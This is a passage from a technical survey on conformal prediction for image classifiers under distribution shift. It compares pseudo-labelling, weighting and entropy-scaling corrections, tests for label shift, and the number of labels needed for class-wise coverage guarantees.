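With label shift, entropy scaling's coverage at severity 1 falls from 96.6% to 79.2%, and both its coverage and set size match the uncorrected results. Correia and Louizos conclude that the method is competitive only without label shift. But random changes in the class mix shouldn't consistently make the classifier more certain. At severity 5, the entropy was high enough to raise coverage by 56 points without label shift, yet the scaling had almost no effect with it. A difference in how the two tests were run seems at least as likely an explanation. On iWildCam, the method still reached 88.6% coverage with added label shift, down from 95.2%.

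At severity 5, prediction sets need about 340 of the 1,000 classes to reach the correct coverage, even with labelled target images. All the methods in the tables move a common threshold without changing how the classes are ranked for each image. They can make the sets large enough to reflect the classifier's uncertainty about a badly corrupted photograph, but smaller sets with the same coverage would require better scores, and probably a better classifier.

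### Pseudo-labels

Another option is to calibrate on the target images, using the classifier's predictions in place of the missing labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* shows why the simplest form of this fails. The predicted class always has the lowest score, so a wrong prediction gives a lower score than the true label would, and the threshold ends up too low. With the paper's score, which compares each class with its strongest competitor, every prediction set then contains at most one class, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

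The paper's remedy is to replace some predictions with random classes:

1. Choose an entropy cutoff. Keep the predicted class for images below it, and draw a class at random for images above it.
2. Using labelled source images, find the highest cutoff that still gives the desired coverage.
3. Apply this cutoff to the target images and compute the threshold from the resulting labels.

Random classes tend to have high scores, which offset the low scores of the wrong predictions. As the classifier becomes less certain on the target data, more images pass the cutoff and the threshold rises. Coverage is never lower than with plain pseudo-labels, but it reaches the intended level only if the random labels raise the threshold enough to make up for the errors. Tuning on the source data can't ensure this.

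The tests combined noise with a change in appearance, at increasing strengths, and had a target of 80%. Set sizes are in brackets.

| Dataset and shift strength | Source calibration | Plain pseudo-labels | With random classes | Entropy scaling | Labelled target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72% (0.7) | 78% (0.8) | 90% (1.0) | 99% (2.0) | 80% (0.8) |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 62% (3.1) | 80% (5.5) |
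| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 52% (0.9) | 49% (0.8) | 91% (3.8) | 61% (1.2) | 80% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 39% (1.2) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56% (5.0) | 26% (0.8) | 86% (24.6) | 84% (20.5) | 80% (17.1) |

Random classes helped in every case, but coverage ranged from 53% to 91%, and a user without labels wouldn't know where in that range their own coverage fell. Entropy scaling did better on MNIST and much worse on CIFAR-10, so neither method is reliably better. The paper assumes that class proportions stay the same. If they changed, its guarantee would weaken by the distance between the old and new proportions. Its results therefore concern changed appearance alone and provide little evidence about both changes together.

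### Choosing a correction

All the methods below use labelled source images and unlabelled target images, so the third column lists only what they need beyond that.

| Method | Assumption | Further data or knowledge | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | Images within each class look the same | Enough source images of each class | Mistakes blur for a change in class proportions |
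| Image-ratio weights | q(y\|x) is unchanged, and the source contains similar images | Features in which source and target overlap | A few images get most of the weight; a changed q(y\|x) stays uncorrected |
| Exponential tilts | The joint ratio has the assumed form, and only one solution fits | Accurate source probabilities and well-chosen features | Wrong weights when images say little about the class |
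| Two-stage weights | The two changes are separable | A feature unrelated to the class in the source | Undercoverage when the changes interact |
| Optimal-transport weights | The true-class scores lie within the chosen range | At least 100 or so labelled source images | Sets too large under mild shifts, too small under severe ones |
| Entropy scaling | Uncertainty rises in step with errors | None | Confident errors, or far too many classes |
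| Pseudo-labels with random classes | Class proportions are unchanged, and the source cutoff suits the target | Separate labelled source images for choosing the cutoff | Undercoverage under severe shifts |

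## What unlabelled images cannot reveal, and how many labels are needed

Every correction based on unlabelled target images assumes something about how their labels relate to the source. Han and colleagues prove that, without any such assumption, a method that has no target labels can't cover every class unless it sometimes returns larger sets than necessary.

### Two targets with the same images

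Suppose a wildlife camera takes 900 clear photographs and 100 blurred ones. The clear photographs show 800 deer and 100 foxes. The blurred ones could all show deer, or they could all show foxes. The images are identical in both cases, so a method without target labels has to treat both cases the same way.

In the second target, half of the 200 foxes are blurred. Even if the sets cover every clear fox, they must include "fox" for 80 of the 100 blurred photographs to reach 90% coverage for foxes. In the first target, all 80 of those entries are wrong, and removing them would not lower any class's coverage. The sets are therefore larger than the first target requires by at least 0.08 classes per photograph.

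In general, let m be the share of images whose labels are in doubt, and θ the share of the class that these images would make up if they all belonged to it. The excess is then at least m(θ − α)/θ, which is 0.1 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.08 in the example. Neither collecting more unlabelled photographs nor choosing the sets at random reduces it. Always returning every class would avoid undercoverage, but the sets would be useless.

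The proof concerns class coverage, but average coverage has the same problem in this example. In either target, one class per photograph is enough for 90% coverage: "deer" for every photograph in the first, and "deer" for clear photographs and "fox" for blurred ones in the second. A user who doesn't know which target is real needs both classes for the blurred photographs, which raises the average set size to 1.1 classes.

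### What an assumption adds

Guarantees are still possible under an assumption that links the target to the source. Label shift keeps the share of fox photographs that are blurred the same in both, while covariate shift does so for the share of blurred photographs that show foxes. Either assumption would rule out at least one of the two targets if the source contained enough blurred photographs. Thresholds set separately for each class on source data then work under label shift, and image-ratio weights can be applied within each class under covariate shift. A known limit on the joint density ratio would also narrow the range of possible targets.

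Assuming the wrong kind of shift can reduce coverage. In Han and colleagues' simulations of pure label shift, coverage of the worst class was about 89% with separate thresholds, but between 80% and 87% with image-ratio weights.

Unlabelled data may not show which restriction is right. Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, compares covariate shift with a slightly weaker form of label shift, in which only the ratios between the class densities must stay the same. Both can fit the target images exactly yet give different class proportions. In the earlier X-ray example, the same rise in opacities implies 30% pneumonia under label shift but about 16% under covariate shift. When both fit, Tasche recommends choosing between them by the direction of causation or, if that is unclear, computing both estimates to see the range.

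### Testing label shift without labels

One consequence of label shift can be checked without target labels: the target outputs must be a mixture of the source's per-class outputs. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this into a test for two classes:

1. Use labelled source images to find the distribution of classifier scores in each class.
2. Find the mixture of the two distributions that is closest to the target scores. One measure of distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions.
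3. Simulate source and target samples of the same sizes from the fitted mixture, to see how large a distance sampling error alone produces.

If the observed distance is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the data are strong evidence against label shift, because no class proportions fit the target scores. The table gives an example with three score levels.

| Score for class 1 | Source, class 1 | Source, class 0 | Target |
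|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% | 35% |
| Middle | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 35% |

Every mixture of the two classes has 15% middle scores, so none can produce the 30% in the target. An equal mixture comes closest, and its cumulative distribution differs from the target's by 7.5 percentage points. With 1,000 target images, the sampling error in these shares is about 1.5 points, so the test would reject label shift if the source sample were also large.

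A good fit doesn't prove label shift. In one simulation by Vaz and colleagues, the source scores of classes 0 and 1 are normally distributed around 0 and 2. The target is 60% class 1, and the scores of class 0 have moved. If they are now centred on 2, both classes have the score distribution that class 1 had in the source. A target consisting entirely of class 1 would then fit perfectly, although 40% of it is class 0. Vaz and colleagues found that the test had high power when no mixture of the source classes' scores could match the target scores, but less power in cases like this one.

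The test is almost useless when there are only two classes and it uses only the predicted class of each image. If recall is 90% for both classes, any predicted share of class 1 between 10% and 90% is consistent with some mixture of the two. The earlier slow-shutter example would therefore pass the test, even though its estimated class proportions were wrong.

Lipton and colleagues also test for a change in the predicted classes, but they assume that any shift is label shift and use the test to check whether the class proportions have changed.

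Vaz and colleagues measured the power of their test only on simulated scores. Roschewitz and colleagues applied a similar idea to chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. After detecting a shift, they estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs and resample the source images to match it. They then compare the resampled images with the new ones, using features from an encoder trained without labels. If no significant difference remains, they attribute the shift to prevalence alone. Otherwise, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the outputs indicates whether prevalence has changed too.

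The method correctly identified shifts in prevalence alone in 85% of trials with 500 target images and 95% with 1,000. It correctly identified changes of scanner or site in an average of 89% of trials with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. When prevalence changed as well, it recognised both changes in every trial on retinal photographs, but in only 77% on PadChest and 79% on mammograms, even with the largest test samples.

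These results are good evidence that image features can help separate common kinds of shift. But the method classifies a shift as a change in prevalence alone when it detects no other difference, so it may miss a subtle change in appearance. The team also created the shifts by resampling existing collections by scanner, site, sex or disease, and did not look for other changes that look like a change in prevalence. Even if every image feature matched, the labels could still be wrong, as in the earlier example of two classes swapping places without changing the overall distribution.

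### Source thresholds on real shifts

Han and colleagues also measured how well source thresholds work when the images' appearance changes. They used CLIP without further training, aimed for 90% coverage and averaged over ten random splits of the data. Each pair in the table gives the figure for a single source threshold, then the figure for a separate source threshold for each class.

| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Mean of the lowest tenth of classes | Worst class | Average set size |
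|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 56.4% → 70.6% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 81.5% → 89.3% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

On noisy CIFAR-100 images, separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst class by 28 points, but average coverage stayed well below 90%. These thresholds can correct for classes that were already harder in the source data, but not for the higher scores that the noise causes.

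On DomainNet, the worst class improved, but the average over the lowest tenth of classes fell by nine points and the sets became almost three times as large. The average probably fell because the single threshold was loose for photographs, covering 97% of them. Classes that were easy to recognise as sketches got stricter thresholds of their own, which no longer covered some of their photographs.

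Separate thresholds can also make almost no difference. In a test on recordings of body movements, Han and colleagues changed the sensor as well as the dataset. Average coverage was about 50% with either kind of threshold, and coverage of the worst class was almost zero. They conclude that the source thresholds alone aren't enough to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

### A labelled audit for every class

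Labelled target images supply the missing information. Han and colleagues propose an audit that needs a random sample of target images from each class. It sets the thresholds so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K classes reach their target coverage at once:

1. For each class, compute the scores of its m labelled images for their true class, and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Find the smallest k for which a binomial variable with m trials and success probability 1 − α has at most a δ/(2K) chance of being k or more.
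3. Use the k-th score as the threshold. If no k up to m is large enough, include the class in every set.

The binomial distribution appears because the k-th score is too low only if at least k of the m scores fall below the correct threshold. Each score does so with probability at most 1 − α. Dividing δ by K allows for errors in any of the classes, and the factor of 2 leaves half of δ for the bound on how far coverage exceeds the target.

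For K classes with m labelled images each, a target coverage of 1 − α and a confidence of 1 − δ, even the highest score is a safe threshold only if (1 − α)^m ≤ δ/(2K). With 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, this requires 74 labelled images per class. The minimum is the same for any classifier because it depends only on the number of classes, the coverage and the confidence.

| Classes | Minimum labels per class | Total |
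|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 84 |
| 10 | 57 | 570 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 |
| 345 | 91 | 31,395 |

Prediction sets built from these minimum numbers of labels are very cautious. With 74 labels, the threshold is the highest of the 74 scores, which gives an average coverage of 74/75, or 98.7%. Han and colleagues measured the effect on set size using recordings of 60 human actions, with new people in the target data. With 79 labels per class, the audit's sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-by-class thresholds fitted to the same labels, and with 149 they were 2.3 times as large.

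Ordinary class-by-class thresholds need fewer labels, but when set from a small target sample they can do worse than the source thresholds. With 19 target labels per action class, mean coverage in the tenth of classes with the lowest coverage was 76%, compared with 79% for source thresholds set from about 334 examples per class. The target thresholds became better than the source thresholds at about 42 labels per class.

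Keeping coverage close to the target takes many more labels. The number per class grows with the logarithm of the number of classes and with the inverse square of the amount by which coverage may exceed the target. By a normal approximation, keeping coverage between 90% and 95% for all 60 classes would take roughly 1,200 labels per class. Han and colleagues prove that no threshold method can improve on this rate of growth in general if the number of labels for each class is fixed in advance. Their proof doesn't cover methods that decide which images to label as they go.

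Rare classes require more labels. If a species appears in 0.5% of photographs, finding 74 examples means labelling 14,800 random photographs on average. Labelling only the photographs that the classifier assigns to the species would be quicker, but the examples found this way tend to have lower scores than the ones the classifier misses, so the threshold would be too low.

Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. Each class needed at least 91 labels for a finite threshold. When they drew 31,395 labels at random, enough for exactly 91 per class if split evenly, an average of 59% of the classes had too few. For a 90% chance that every class had enough, the expected number of labels for the rarest class had to be about 1.5 times the minimum, which at these proportions means about 180,000 labels in total.

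### Fewer labels for average coverage

Average coverage needs far fewer labels because all the classes share one threshold. Ordinary split conformal prediction on random target images needs nine labels for 90% coverage, whatever the shift, as long as the target distribution then stays the same. With so few labels, coverage varies a lot between calibration samples. Its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 labels and about 1 with 1,000. A user who wants 95% confidence that average coverage is at least 90% can apply the audit's binomial rule to all the images together, which takes at least 29 labels. With 60 classes, the minimum for covering every class is about 150 times as high.

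A small labelled sample can also support a label-shift correction. Vaz and colleagues average the prevalence among labelled target images with the estimate from unlabelled ones, giving more weight to the one with the smaller expected error. If the two errors are independent and similar in size, the average has about 30% less error than either estimate alone. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) proposes a sequential test that can check, as labels arrive, whether a correction chosen beforehand predicts them better than the original model.

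Between average coverage and coverage of every class, there is a compromise. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use part of the labelled target sample to train a second model, which predicts whether the classifier is right about an image. They use the rest to set thresholds, in one of two ways:

- **Adjusted probabilities:** In a two-class problem, if the classifier predicts a tumour and the second model gives it a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% for a tumour and 30% for no tumour. A single threshold then guarantees average coverage.
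- **Reliability groups:** The second model divides the images into groups by how reliable it expects the classifier to be, and the thresholds guarantee coverage within each group.

Zhou and colleagues tested both on Camelyon17 and CIFAR-10, using 200 to 2,000 labelled target images. In the main tests, 90% of the target images came from the original distribution, and the other 10% came from another hospital or had severely altered contrast. On Camelyon17, every method reached 90% average coverage, but ordinary recalibration covered too few of the images on which the classifier was often wrong. The audited versions covered more of them with sets of about the same average size. Retraining the classifier on the new labels gave overly large sets.

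The group guarantee applies to the groups the second model forms, which may differ from the truly reliable and unreliable images. Suppose 20% of images are truly unreliable and the model puts 2% of all images in the wrong group. The coverage Zhou and colleagues can guarantee for the truly unreliable images then falls from 90% to 79%. Neither version guarantees coverage for each class, so the prediction sets could still omit the true label for every image of a rare class.
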